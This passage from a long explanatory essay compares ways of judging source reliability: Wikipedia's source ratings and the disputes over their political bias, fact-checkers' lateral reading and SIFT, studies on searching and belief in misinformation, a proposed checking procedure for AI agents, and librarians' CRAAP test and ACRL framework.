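The listing may not account for the whole decline in citations. Editors tend to discuss a source once they have begun to distrust it, so some of these citations might have disappeared anyway, and warnings and blocks in the software also reduce citations. The researchers left the two best-known cases, the Daily Mail and The Sun, out of their main analysis because editors had debated the status of both more than once. The study can't show whether the articles became more accurate, because an editor who removes a bad citation may find a better one, delete the statement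 or leave it unsourced.

The list also doesn't cover most of what Wikipedia cites. In *What did Elon change?*, generally reliable sources account for 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations, generally unreliable ones for 2.9% and blacklisted ones for 0.04%. Most of the remaining citations are presumably to unrated sources. Grokipedia has a worse mix by this measure, with 7.7% generally reliable, 5.4% generally unreliable and 0.1% blacklisted. The comparison is weak evidence about accuracy, because Wikipedia should be expected to do better on a scale that its own editors built and use.

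Each language edition makes its own rules, and few have a comparable list. Baigutanova and colleagues found such lists in 12 editions in May 2023, and only six of the lists were still being maintained. The Persian list had 14 sources, the Russian list had 60 domains, and the Chinese list had 211. The English list also included 15% of the Russian entries and 17.5% of the Chinese entries. Sources on the English list appear in 11.6% of Russian articles, about twice as many articles as sources on the Russian list do.

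Editors of different language editions also rate the same sources differently. The Russian online newspaper lenta.ru, which English editors have blacklisted, is commonly cited in the Russian and Armenian editions. Huanqiu.com, a Chinese tabloid that supports the Communist Party, is commonly cited in the Chinese edition, although English editors consider it untrustworthy. Some domains that English editors have deprecated or blacklisted have a "no consensus" rating in Russian or Chinese. These differences don't prove that either side is wrong about accuracy, since a Russian editor writing about a provincial town may have nothing better than lenta.ru. But a developer who adopts the English list adopts the judgments of one community, made with the sources available in English.

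Bad sources seem to spread between Wikipedia's language editions. The Daily Mail, for example, appeared in 181 of them. For each source, Baigutanova and colleagues compared the English articles that cite it with the articles that cite it in another language. They divided the number of topics in both sets by the number in either. If 100 English articles and 50 Spanish ones cite a site, and 30 topics are common to both, the score is 30/120, or 0.25. Deprecated and blacklisted sources scored significantly higher than generally reliable ones. Copying from English would produce this pattern, but a famous newspaper could also score low because editors in each language cite it in different articles.

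Translation is probably one way that deprecated or blacklisted sources spread between Wikipedia's language editions. Among Uzbek articles that cite such a source, 73% began as translations, and the figure for Hebrew is 58%. It is below 5% in several large editions, including Russian, German and Japanese. The share of all Uzbek articles that began as translations may also be high, which would make the 73% weaker evidence that translation spreads these sources.

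### The dispute over political bias

The list's critics mostly object to its treatment of political sources, and they often cite the American broadcaster Fox News. Editors decided in 2010 that Fox was politically biased but generally reliable. In July 2020 they stopped rating it as generally reliable for politics and science. They said Fox had downplayed COVID-19 and had reported on nonexistent "no-go zones" for non-Muslims in British cities. They also cited allegations that it spread misinformation about climate change.

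A further discussion in 2022 ran to about 637,000 characters, according to *Discussion report* (2022) in The Signpost, a newspaper by Wikipedia editors. Some editors wanted to call the website generally unreliable and others marginally reliable. The closing statement on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard recorded a consensus only that the website's reliability was unclear, and editors could no longer use it for exceptional claims about politics or science. After another formal discussion in 2023, editors began treating its coverage of both subjects as generally unreliable.

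The main question in these discussions was whether the source was unreliable or only biased. Wikipedia requires its articles to be neutral but not their sources, so a partisan outlet that checks its facts should count as reliable. In March 2025, an editor asked whether the verdict also covered local television stations that Fox owns. Another replied on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard that it probably covered articles reposted from Fox News but not a station's own reporting. It is sensible to judge articles by who produced them, but a single score for each domain can't reflect that distinction.

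In 2024, 120 editors spent two months discussing the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, and split its rating by topic. They still consider it generally reliable on most subjects, including hate groups and extremism in the United States. On antisemitism unconnected with Israel or Zionism, they decide case by case. They consider it generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, including related antisemitism, because they found that it acts as a pro-Israeli advocacy group and has repeatedly published false or misleading statements without retracting them. They trust its database of hate symbols on whether a symbol exists, but not on the symbol's history.

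The Media Research Center, a conservative American group that monitors the press, argued in 2025 that Wikipedia in effect blacklists right-leaning media. The ratings offer evidence for this claim. Editors consider CNN and The Guardian generally reliable, the Daily Wire generally unreliable and the Daily Caller fit for deprecation. The ratings of two American magazines with strong political outlooks are also awkward for defenders of the list, because editors rate the left-wing The Nation generally reliable and the right-wing National Review only marginally reliable.

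Ashley Rindsberg, a journalist who has written about Wikipedia for the American publication Pirate Wires, argued in a 2024 article that a coordinated group of about forty editors had turned coverage of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict against Israel. Even without coordination, a discussion of a source that runs for months favours people with time and strong feelings, so the reputation it records may be the source's reputation among those people.

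More than 40 Jewish organisations criticised the ADL decision, among them the Jewish Federations of North America and B'nai B'rith International, and the ADL called it part of a campaign to delegitimise the organisation. The critics have a reasonable point about expertise, because the ADL has followed antisemitism for more than a century, and deciding when hostility to Israel becomes antisemitism takes specialist judgement that anonymous volunteers may lack. They could also point out that editors consider Amnesty International, another advocacy organisation with strong views on the conflict, generally reliable for facts. The editors answer that they acted on false statements the ADL had left uncorrected, and not on its advocacy alone. That is a good reason if the examples hold up, which anyone can check because the discussion is public.

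The defenders' best argument is that Wikipedia's system is open. Its editors publish their reasons, keep the discussions, and can reopen a case when new evidence appears. Search companies don't usually explain publicly why they rank one newspaper above another. Stephen Harrison, who has covered Wikipedia for Slate, has stressed that the ratings neither approve sources in advance nor ban them. Omer Benjakob of the Israeli newspaper Haaretz argued in 2020 that Wikipedia was much more effective than Facebook at fighting fake news.

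The ratings also include evidence that editors are not simply partisan. Editors have deprecated the left-wing site Occupy Democrats and consider AlterNet, Daily Kos and the British site The Canary generally unreliable. They consider The Wall Street Journal and the Daily Telegraph generally reliable. They gave the same rating to Check Your Fact, a fact-checking site owned by the deprecated Daily Caller, because its newsroom is independent.

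If outlets on one side publish more falsehoods, fair judges will reject more of them, so a lopsided list doesn't by itself prove bias. Baigutanova and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Puyu Yang and Giovanni Colavizza that found a moderate but systematic liberal tilt in the news sources that English Wikipedia cites. The tilt remained after they controlled for the outlets' factual reliability, so accuracy doesn't seem to explain all of it. However, the study covers which sources editors cite, not how editors rate them.

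Baigutanova and colleagues also mention research in which separate ratings of news sites largely agreed. This agreement is reassuring only if the raters don't share blind spots, as Barnett's chicken experts do. A more convincing test would be to take factual claims from outlets on both sides, remove the outlets' names and check the claims against what later became known.

In *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* (2023), the political scientist Sverrir Steinsson explains how Wikipedia's rules came to favour mainstream sources so strongly. Steinsson found that articles on subjects such as pseudoscience and conspiracy theories once gave fringe views considerable credence but later described them as false. From the start, the rules left it unclear whether neutrality meant giving both sides a hearing or following the best sources even if they all supported one side. Editors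 who held the second view won important early disputes. Many of their opponents then became discouraged and left, and others had to leave, which made the next dispute easier to win.

Steinsson's account partly supports both camps. Wikipedia became more reliable on the topics studied, which supports the defenders, but this happened partly because one group of editors left, and the consensus behind a rating is a consensus among those who stayed. Readers gained when the departed editors believed in quack cures, but in a political dispute where both sides have some of the facts, the same process could drive out people who were right.

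### How the rules do on the five tests

The rules plausibly favour sources with high likelihood ratios, but the evidence is mostly indirect. The citation study measures what editors do, and Steinsson's evidence comes from topics on which scientists or historians largely agree, where a rule that follows the mainstream will do well. The rules are less suited to cases where the mainstream is wrong or late, because an editor then has to wait until a reliable source publishes the correction.

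Few standards match sources to claims better than Wikipedia's. Its editors accept Burke's Peerage for genealogy, the insurance broker Aon for storm damage, and the database Behind the Voice Actors for who played which role, though a listing there doesn't count as evidence that the subject is notable. These judgments come close to rating reliability claim by claim, because they apply to a kind of claim and often to a particular period. Most of this detail is in the written summaries, so an AI system has to read them to use it.

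Any two people who look up the rating for CNET's 2021 articles will find the same answer, but they might not have reached it separately. The Wikipedia editors who debated Fox News read the same evidence and still disagreed, and most sources on the web have no rating to look up. A developer who wants different graders to apply the rules consistently would need to define what counts as a reputation for fact-checking, which the policy leaves to judgement.

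The rules resist some kinds of gaming. A publisher can add an author biography to a page in minutes, but a reputation among other publications takes years to build. A company can still buy a reputation by buying an established site, as Red Ventures did with CNET, and editors downgraded CNET only about three months after the AI articles began. The film database AllMovie became a mirror of Wikimedia content after it was sold, so an editor who cites it may unknowingly be citing Wikipedia. AI-written text makes this kind of loop more common. Editors also mark a discussion of a source as stale after four calendar years, but they generally assume that the old rating still holds.

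Volunteers have already done the hard work of rating sources, so a developer can put the ratings into a prompt or a filter with little effort. Even reading the full entries for a few dozen pages would take a model little compute. But this saves work only for sources that editors have discussed. If nobody has discussed a clinic's website, a local paper or a blog, an editor must look elsewhere for evidence of its reputation, and a search system would have to do the same.

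## How professional fact-checkers judge an unfamiliar source

Most websites have no entry in Wikipedia's list of rated sources, so anyone judging them needs another method. Fact-checkers use lateral reading. The best-known evidence for it comes from Wineburg and McGrew's *Lateral Reading* (2017), which compared ten fact-checkers from well-regarded news and fact-checking organisations with ten academic historians and 25 first-year Stanford undergraduates. The study included historians because asking who wrote a document, and why, is central to their work. Participants thought aloud as they judged live websites, and they could search anywhere they liked.

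### Three tasks

In the first task, participants read two articles about bullying on different sites and had five minutes per site to judge how far they could trust it on the subject. One article came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the world's largest professional organisation of paediatricians, with 64,000 members. The other came from the American College of Pediatricians, which has perhaps 200 to 500 members and broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's article advises schools not to single out any group of pupils as especially likely to be bullied.

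In the second task, participants judged minimumwage.com, which argues that higher wages raise food prices and cost jobs. The site says it is a project of the Employment Policies Institute, which describes itself as a nonprofit research organisation. Both are products of Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, and neither website mentions the firm.

In the third task, participants read a news report about nine pupils who had sued California over teacher tenure. They then had five minutes to find out who had paid the pupils' legal bill of more than a million dollars. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur.

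| Measure (averages, unless stated) | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for describing the College (0–2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Score for describing the Academy (0–2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Time before leaving the College's page | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
| Score on minimumwage.com, before any hint (0–4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Share who traced it to Berman | 100% | 60% | 40% |
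| Time taken to trace it | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |
| Score on who funded the lawsuit (0–4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Time taken to name the funder | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

The times cover only the people who got that far. Two historians and nine students never left the College's page at all.

Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable. Five historians would not choose between the two, and 15 of the 25 students chose the College. One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page, then searched for its name and read about the split on Wikipedia. When he went back to the article, he saw that the advice about not singling out groups probably referred to pupils such as gay children, and said he would never have known that from the article alone.

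Seven of the historians commented on the article's reference list, and several trusted the article more because it cited real journals. Students praised the bullet points, the official-looking logo and the lack of advertisements. One student thought the ".org" address might mean government funding.

Careful reading of minimumwage.com could not reveal its owner because the site didn't include that information. One fact-checker left the site after six seconds, found the institute's description of itself "profoundly not helpful", and searched for its name. She passed over the first four results and opened a SourceWatch entry that called the institute a front group, then checked this against a National Public Radio story cited in the entry. This took her a little over two minutes. A historian also tried searching, but she typed the site's name as separate words, and every result on the page came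 from the organisation she was investigating.

The lawsuit task's scoring favours the fact-checkers' habits, because full marks required finding Welch's name in an established outlet and confirming it elsewhere. Students found the name fastest, but often on partisan sites.

The sample is small, and the researchers picked the sites. Two of the three tasks involved organisations whose appearance is misleading, which is where leaving the page helps most. The scores also mainly measure whether people found out who was behind a site, not whether the site's statements were true. Some historians also searched well. Two of the ten worked much like the fact-checkers, and McGrew's *Internet or Archive?* identifies successful approaches among both professions on a contested historical question.

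### Lateral reading, click restraint and SIFT

Lateral reading is named after the browser tabs that the fact-checkers opened side by side. The reader glances at the page, searches for what others have written about the organisation behind it, and only then returns to the page. Vertical reading means staying on the page and judging it by its contents and design.

The second technique is click restraint, or scanning the search results before opening any of them. In the lawsuit task, one fact-checker spent nearly 20 seconds reading the addresses and snippets. She skipped the first three results, which all came from Welch's own organisation, and opened three news articles and Wikipedia. Fact-checkers often scanned the whole first page of results, and sometimes the second and third, because they knew that publishers can manipulate their ranking. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues found that ChatGPT's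 citations favour pages near the top of the results.

Mike Caulfield, who teaches digital literacy, turned these habits into four moves known as SIFT:

- **Stop** before reading on or sharing, and ask whether you know the source.
- **Investigate the source** by finding out who is behind it.
- **Find better coverage** of the same claim.
- **Trace** claims, quotations and images to their original context.

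The third move, finding a better source, can make the second move, investigating the original source, unnecessary. Someone who wants to know whether a drug works does not have to check the reputation of the first blog that mentions it if a good review article is easy to find.

Caulfield also needed a way for students to decide which coverage is better. In a textbook chapter that Lumen Learning republishes, he explains that he adopted Wikipedia's guidelines because they help people with opposed politics argue about sources on common terms. He reduces them to three criteria:

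- Process means having ways to check facts and correct mistakes. The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal lean in different directions, but fact-checkers of all political views use both.
- Expertise depends on the question. A health inspector knows about violations of the health code without being a scholar of the subject.
- Aim covers what the source is trying to achieve and what it stands to lose by being wrong. A retraction can end a scientist's career, while an advocacy blog can twist facts daily without consequences.

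Aim goes further than having no stake in the subject, since a source with no stake may also have no reason to be careful.

Fact-checking organisations also have rules for the sources they cite. The International Fact-Checking Network, based at the Poynter Institute, has a code of principles that requires signatories to identify their significant evidence, with links where possible, so that readers can repeat the work. Signatories must also use the best available primary sources, check the key parts of a claim against more than one named source, and disclose any interests that might affect what a source says.

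Fact-checkers' preference for primary sources is nearly the reverse of Wikipedia's. They interpret raw evidence for a living and can call the people involved, while Wikipedia has good reason to stop anonymous volunteers from interpreting it. The better rule for an AI system depends on how well it reads a court filing or a table of data. Primary sources can also be the wrong place to look. One historian in the lawsuit task spent nearly three minutes on the original court brief, which never mentions Welch.

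### Can people learn it?

Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, studied 230 students in a first-year civics course. Four instructors each taught some classes with six sessions on an earlier version of Caulfield's moves and others with the normal curriculum. Students then judged four items, such as a photograph of supposedly mutated flowers near the Fukushima nuclear plant. They earned 4 points on an item for searching elsewhere and reaching the right verdict, and 1 point for only reacting to the content.

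Both groups averaged about 1.2 before the lessons. Afterwards the 136 students who were taught averaged 2.2, while the 94 others still averaged 1.2. With other factors held constant, the taught students had 5.7 times the odds of a higher score (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 13.7). But they earned full marks on only about one item in four. The scale also exaggerates how much the lessons improved accuracy, because an untaught student who rightly distrusted a baking-soda cure for cancer without searching got only 1 point. Caulfield co-authored the study, and the final test came only weeks after the lessons.

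Edutopia, an education website, describes a trial in school government classes. Students who had six 50-minute lessons improved their scores by 71%, compared with 25% for students in ordinary classes.

A short tip has much less effect. In *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2022) showed British adults a Facebook-style post and asked whether its scientific content was valid. Some first saw a pop-up explaining lateral reading and click restraint, which they typically read for 11 seconds. In the first experiment, with 2,384 people, 78% judged the post correctly with or without the pop-up. The second experiment, with 3,003 people, used publishers that few of them knew. In that experiment, 64.6% were correct without help, 66.2% with the pop-up, 71.2% when a correct answer doubled their pay, and 72.9% with both. The pop-up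 had no statistically significant effect on correct verdicts, but it led more people to search.

People were also less likely to use the techniques when they trusted the publisher. Among those who saw the pop-up in the first experiment, 20% used both techniques for an unknown source and 7% for a trusted one. Skipping the techniques saves time and is reasonable if the publisher deserves the trust.

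Reviews of the wider research are cautiously positive about lateral reading. *ReadProbe* (2023), which describes an early AI tool for the technique, cites a survey that counts it among the effective interventions against misinformation, but adds that researchers have not agreed on a definition. *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier studies that teaching lateral reading improves accuracy. It adds that learners still rely on weak signs of credibility and that the benefits of information-literacy teaching fade without reinforcement.

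### When searching makes people less accurate

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments that seem to show the opposite. They had professional fact-checkers rate popular news articles, most less than three days old. They then asked members of the public whether the articles were true, and encouraged or required some participants to search online first.

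Searching increased belief in false or misleading articles in all five experiments. In the first, the share of people who rated these articles as true rose by 5.7 percentage points, from about 30% to 36%. The increase was between 6.6 and 7.1 points in the next three experiments and 10.7 points in the fifth. In the second experiment, people rated an article, searched, and rated it again. Of those who had correctly called it false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to false.

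Searching also increased belief in true articles. In the first and fifth experiments, this increase (7.2 and 15 points) was larger than the increase for false articles. In the other three, it was smaller, at less than 5 points, and in two of those it was not statistically significant. Searching therefore did not consistently make people better at telling true articles from false ones.

The fifth experiment suggests why. With participants' consent, a browser extension recorded their Google results. Searches about false articles exposed 38% of people to at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% for true articles. About 9% of searches repeated the article's headline or address. When the article was false, 77% of those searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches that included "engineered" returned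 an unreliable site 63% of the time, and searches for "famine" without that word never did. Researchers use the term "data void" for a topic or phrase on which search engines have little credible material to return.

Belief in false articles rose among people who got at least a tenth of their search results from unreliable news sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. This is a correlation, because the people who got unreliable results had often searched differently. The labels are uncertain because the professional fact-checkers agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two judges) of 0.42. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles whose label would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind, the effect was in the same direction but lost statistical significance in two of the four studies they re-analysed.

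The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different activities. Brodsky's students spent weeks learning what to search for, while Aslett's participants were briefly encouraged to search. Wineburg and McGrew's fact-checkers looked up the organisation behind a page, and other people had been writing about that organisation for years. Many of Aslett's participants searched for the story itself, which was new and covered mainly by unreliable sites. The effect was just as large when new participants judged the same articles three to six months later, and most false stories never get a fact-check.

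An AI system can make the same mistake when it turns a user's question into a search query. If it copies a distinctive phrase from a false article, it may retrieve ten pages that use the phrase and treat them as ten confirmations.

### A procedure for an AI agent

A developer can combine the fact-checkers' habits, the SIFT moves and Aslett's results into a procedure for checking a page before an agent uses it. The procedure's limits are starting points to test. The six-page budget comes from the average number of sites that fact-checkers visited before reaching a verdict on minimumwage.com.

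1. Record the claim and the page's publisher, author and date. Ignore the page's design and its description of itself.
2. If the agent already has good information about this publisher for this topic and period, go to step 6.
3. Search for the publisher's name in quotation marks with a word such as "funding" or "owner", and exclude the publisher's own site.
4. Read every title, address and snippet on the first page of results before opening any. Choose pages from outlets the agent already knows.
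5. Look for who owns and funds the publisher, how accurate it has been, and whether it has a stake in this claim. Stop when two pages with separate origins agree, or after six pages. If the answer is still unclear, mark the publisher as unknown.
6. Search for the claim in neutral words, avoiding the headline and any unusual phrase. Trace reports that resemble each other to their original.
7. Stop when a suitable source with no stake in the claim supports or contradicts it. Require two with separate origins if a mistake could do serious harm.
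8. If only unknown publishers support the claim, reword the search once. If that fails, tell the user that the search found no reliable source.

In step 8, the agent should not become more confident because it finds more unknown pages. It also should not treat "unknown" as "false", since few people may have written about a good local newspaper.

Step 6 matters even when the publisher is excellent. In the PayPal case from the first section, lateral reading would have confirmed that PayPal's website belongs to PayPal, and the agent would have trusted the outdated article even more. The agent could have caught the mistake only by searching for newer coverage.

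An agent can open dozens of pages in the time a fact-checker needs for one, and it doesn't get bored, so it can investigate publishers that a person would accept without checking. But step 4 depends on knowing which outlets to trust for information about a publisher. Fact-checkers already had this knowledge. They knew, for example, that Daily Kos is liberal and the Daily Caller conservative. Without it, the agent would have to investigate the pages it uses to investigate the publisher, and so on without end. Levy's worry about starting trust applies here too, because wrong beliefs about the first few outlets will spread to the rest.

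Models learn a good deal about well-known outlets in training. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) found that their ratings often match those of professional raters even when the models have not seen any of the outlet's content. That knowledge doesn't help with a new site. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) asked Meta's Llama 3.3 about sites it had no knowledge of. The model rated gooddaytemple.com low because it could find no information about the site. This matched the rating by Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run website that assesses outlets, but the same reasoning would give any new site a low rating, even a reliable one. An agent that knows nothing about a site should search for information about it.

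### AI systems that investigate sources

Researchers have built systems that do part of this work. Schlichtkrull (2024), in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, collected 6,709 short profiles of outlets from Media Bias/Fact Check and asked models to write such profiles. Models did much better when they could retrieve documents than when they relied on memory. The profiles helped human readers and models that answer from retrieved pages. *MEDIAREF* (2026) describes a similar method, in which a model drafts a profile, runs targeted searches about the outlet's ownership, history, political bias and record in fact-checks, and revises the draft with the passages it finds.

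The most direct test is a competition called DRAGUN, part of a long-running American series of evaluations of search systems. Zhang, Smucker and Clarke (2026), in *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems that Help Readers*, describe how it worked. For each of 30 news articles, systems had to propose ten questions that a careful reader should investigate and write a 250-word report to help the reader judge the article. Three human assessors per article had already done their own lateral reading. They looked into the publisher, the author, the main claims and the wider context, and wrote down what a reader ought to know. Each question in their rubric carried 4, 2 or 1 points according to its importance, and a report's score was:

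score = sum of (question's points × share of its expected answers covered) / total points

Suppose a rubric has three questions, worth 4, 2 and 1 points. A report that fully answers the first, half answers the second and misses the third scores (4 + 1)/7, or 0.71. A separate score counts contradictions, so wrong facts show up even when a report is fluent.

On most articles, the entrants' best questions combined would have covered most of the rubric, but each system covered a different part. One entrant, described in *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026), retrieved more relevant pages from more trustworthy sites, yet its questions and reports matched the assessors' rubrics only moderately, so finding good pages was apparently easier than knowing what to ask.

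DRAGUN tests only part of the procedure above. Systems searched a fixed collection of 11 million documents rather than the live web. The scores measure how much of the information assessors considered important appears in a report, but not whether the report helps readers make better judgements.

Churina and colleagues' system, Althea, looks up a source's record on Media Bias/Fact Check, finds existing fact-checks, and gathers evidence and arguments on both sides of a claim. On a standard set of claims that fact-checkers had already judged, Althea scored 0.57 on macro-F1, a measure that gives each type of verdict equal weight, and the next-best system scored 0.53. The researchers then had 961 American adults judge claims under one of four conditions. Ten days later, those who returned judged new claims without Althea's help.

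| Condition | Correct, first session | Correct, new claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| Althea's verdict with its evidence | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Guided exploration with Althea | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Searching for themselves | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| Reading unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |

Althea helped a lot while people were using it, but ten days later they did no better on new claims than people who had read unrelated news. People who had searched for themselves did much better. This comparison is less reliable, because the researchers recruited the self-search group separately and only 46% of it returned, against 67% to 75% of the other groups. People who found the task hard may have dropped out. If the result holds, users who rely on an AI system's verdicts will not gradually become good at catching its mistakes, so the system's own choice of sources matters more.

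The self-search group's first session also helps explain Aslett's findings. In that session, searching was associated with higher accuracy, and for nearly every claim, participants could find an existing professional fact-check by searching.

### How sound a criterion is it?

Lateral reading is a good way to find out who is behind a source, but there is less evidence that it leads people to true beliefs. Scorers in Wineburg and McGrew's study reached a kappa of 0.90 when grading what participants had concluded about the sites, while the professionals in Aslett's study reached only 0.42 when judging whether new articles were true. The tasks and kappa statistics differ, but the gap is large. A developer can expect graders to agree on whether an agent identified the Employment Policies Institute's backers, but to agree less often on whether the institute's claim about Danish wages is misleading.

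How much a background check counts against a source also depends on the claim. Berman and Company's clients have a stake in the minimum wage, so its site's article on that subject needs support from elsewhere, but the same site could be a good source for what the restaurant industry argues. An agent that stores only "front group, do not use" would reject the site for both purposes.

The extra reading is manageable if the agent checks only the pages it means to cite. ChatGPT's slower setting cites about eight pages per answer, so reading six background pages for each one would add fewer than 50 pages. The agent could also store each profile and reuse it until it goes out of date or the publisher changes hands.

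Lateral reading resists the easiest kind of manipulation, because a better logo or a longer reference list doesn't help the publisher. The publisher can still try to fill the search results with favourable pages, as the historian's failed search on minimumwage.com illustrates.

The method also relies heavily on Wikipedia. Two of the fact-checkers whose searches Wineburg and McGrew describe in detail went there first, Brodsky's students learned to add "Wikipedia" to their searches, and DRAGUN's sample rubric cites it to describe what kind of outlet The Verge is. An agent that uses both Wikipedia's ratings and a lateral search that ends at Wikipedia may therefore be counting the judgment of one group of editors twice.

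## Librarians' checklists and the information-literacy framework

Academic librarians often have a single class session to teach students how to judge a source, so a short list of questions suits them. The best-known list is the CRAAP test. Sarah Blakeslee, a librarian at California State University, Chico, coined the acronym in 2004 for a course she was teaching. LOEX Quarterly, a periodical on library teaching, published Blakeslee's *The CRAAP Test* (2004) that autumn.

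### Twenty-five questions about a page

The test's five headings cover about 25 questions. Blakeslee, in *CRAAP Test Separates Good Resources from Bad*, uses the claim that zinc can lessen the symptoms of COVID-19 as an example. A student who finds a page making that claim would ask questions like these:

- **Currency:** When did the page appear, and has anyone updated it? A page from March 2020 is older than most of the research.
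- **Relevance:** Does it answer this question? A page about zinc and the common cold does not.
- **Authority:** Who wrote and published it, and what qualifies them? Does the web address reveal anything?
- **Accuracy:** Does the page give evidence? Can the student verify it in another source? Are there spelling mistakes?
- **Purpose:** Is the publisher informing people or selling something? Blakeslee advises against getting this information from sites that sell zinc supplements.

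Mike Caulfield, who devised the SIFT moves, has traced the CRAAP test's criteria largely to those librarians use when deciding what to add to a collection. Those criteria work well for choosing among books that publishers have already edited, but a web page may have had no editor.

### When the checklist misleads

Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2020), in *Educating for Misunderstanding*, argued that common ways of teaching digital literacy make students easier to deceive. Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Civic Preparation for the Digital Age*, analysed how 263 college students evaluated online sources about public policy. Most used ineffective strategies, many of which matched advice on college and university websites. This match doesn't prove that the advice caused the mistakes, since people who have never seen a checklist also judge pages by their appearance.

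Kaufman, Ellis and Brown (2024), in *What Analyzing Student Evaluations Can Tell Us About Source Evaluation Methods*, followed 118 undergraduates on a library research course at Wake Forest University. Before any teaching, the students judged a Wall Street Journal opinion piece that misrepresented a 1988 study of global warming. Only 23% judged it correctly, and many of the others trusted the newspaper's name or its writers' credentials.

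The students then learned either the CRAAP test or SIFT and judged "The Masking Debate is Settled", an article on the website of the Brownstone Institute, which campaigns against mask mandates. Its author, Robert Malone, is a doctor who did early research related to mRNA vaccines and later promoted ivermectin for COVID-19. Kaufman and her co-authors considered the article unreliable, partly because it picks facts selectively from a respected review of the research.

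| Student's verdict | CRAAP test (49 students) | SIFT (69 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 39% | 65% |
| Half-correct (contradictory or badly reasoned) | 29% | 17% |
| Incorrect | 33% | 17% |

The gap is larger than chance would usually produce in groups of this size. But Kaufman and colleagues report the results from before the teaching only for all 118 students combined, so the SIFT students may have been better from the start. The test also used only one article, and a search for its author's name quickly turns up warnings.

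Students who reached the wrong verdict with the CRAAP test were more likely than the others to have gone through all five of its steps. They relied on Malone's degrees and on the article's sources. One wrote that the references showed the authors "are not just making stuff up". About 63% of the 19 students who reached the right verdict had looked up the authors on Google or Wikipedia, which the test doesn't explicitly tell students to do.

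More than half of SIFT users skipped at least one step, usually the last, tracing claims to their origin. One student found Malone's Wikipedia article but took from it a quote in which the Brownstone Institute described itself.

Defenders of the CRAAP test can answer that it was never meant to keep students on the page they are evaluating. Its accuracy questions include whether the information can be verified elsewhere, and it is hard to establish an author's qualifications without looking the author up. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Information Literacy*, a textbook chapter for nursing students, adds that the test is intended to help students decide how to use sources, not to exclude them. Kaufman and colleagues also think that critics were too quick to discard the whole test and that some of its questions are still worth teaching.

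This defence is fair to the list but is weak evidence that the list works well for students. A student can answer most of the 25 questions without leaving the page, so the one or two that require a search are easy to neglect. A developer who pastes the list into a prompt can expect the same problem from a model that is given only the page, because the model will have to answer the question about outside confirmation from memory or from the publisher's description of itself.

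### Six frames

The Association of College and Research Libraries (ACRL), a division of the American Library Association, published a set of competency standards in 2000. It replaced them with the *Framework for Information Literacy for Higher Education* (2015), which it formally adopted in January 2016. The *Framework* is much broader than a checklist. It consists of six "frames", each built on what educational theorists call a threshold concept, an idea that, once grasped, changes how a learner understands a whole subject.

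| Frame | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Authority Is Constructed and Contextual | Communities recognise different kinds of authority, and the question determines which kind a reader needs |
| Information Creation as a Process | How people made something, including any editing or review, affects what it is good for |
| Information Has Value | Information can be a commodity or a means of influence, and money and law affect who gets to publish |
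| Research as Inquiry | Answers lead to new questions |
| Scholarship as Conversation | Specialists argue over long periods, and one paper is one contribution |
| Searching as Strategic Exploration | A good search changes course as the searcher learns more |

Each frame lists knowledge practices, which are abilities, and dispositions, which are attitudes such as persistence or an open mind.

The authority frame is the most relevant to deciding which sources to believe. Gonzaga University's *ACRL Framework for Information Literacy in Higher Education*, a library guide that reproduces the 2016 wording, lists three types of authority: subject expertise, societal position such as public office, and special experience such as taking part in a historic event. Under this frame, a reader should first identify the question and then decide which type of authority can answer it.

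Suppose a river floods a town. Someone who lives by the river is the right authority on whether the warning siren sounded that night. The town's emergency manager is the right authority on which streets are under an evacuation order, because the manager issues it. A hydrologist who has studied the river is the right authority on whether a new dam upstream made the flood worse.

All three lose that authority when the question changes. Suppose a resident would report a silent siren 80% of the time if it had failed and 10% of the time if it had worked, which gives the report a likelihood ratio of 8. The manager, who is responsible for the siren, might claim it worked in 95% of cases where it did and 50% of cases where it didn't, a ratio of only 1.9. The frame's word "contextual" means much the same as claim-relative reliability, although ACRL reached the idea without using probabilities.

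### The charge of relativism

The word "constructed" drew more objections than "contextual". In *The new Framework*, Rinne (2017), a librarian at Concordia University in Minnesota, called the authority frame untenable because it fails to acknowledge how authority depends on truth. He argued that ACRL could not avoid the subject of truth. The framework makes ethical claims, for example, which ACRL presumably thinks are true. He also argued that claims to truth cannot all be reduced to plays for power. In *Is Authority Always Constructed and Contextual?*, Rinne (2016) had suggested a milder title for the frame, along the lines of "Issues of Authority are Contextual and Nuanced".

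Rose-Wiles (2024), in *The Framing of Authority in the ACRL Framework on Information Literacy*, is more sympathetic and credits the frame on authority with recognising the biases of scholarly publishing. But she finds the concepts of truth and belief "conspicuously absent", warns that the frame could promote relativism, and says it doesn't make clear how expertise relates to authority.

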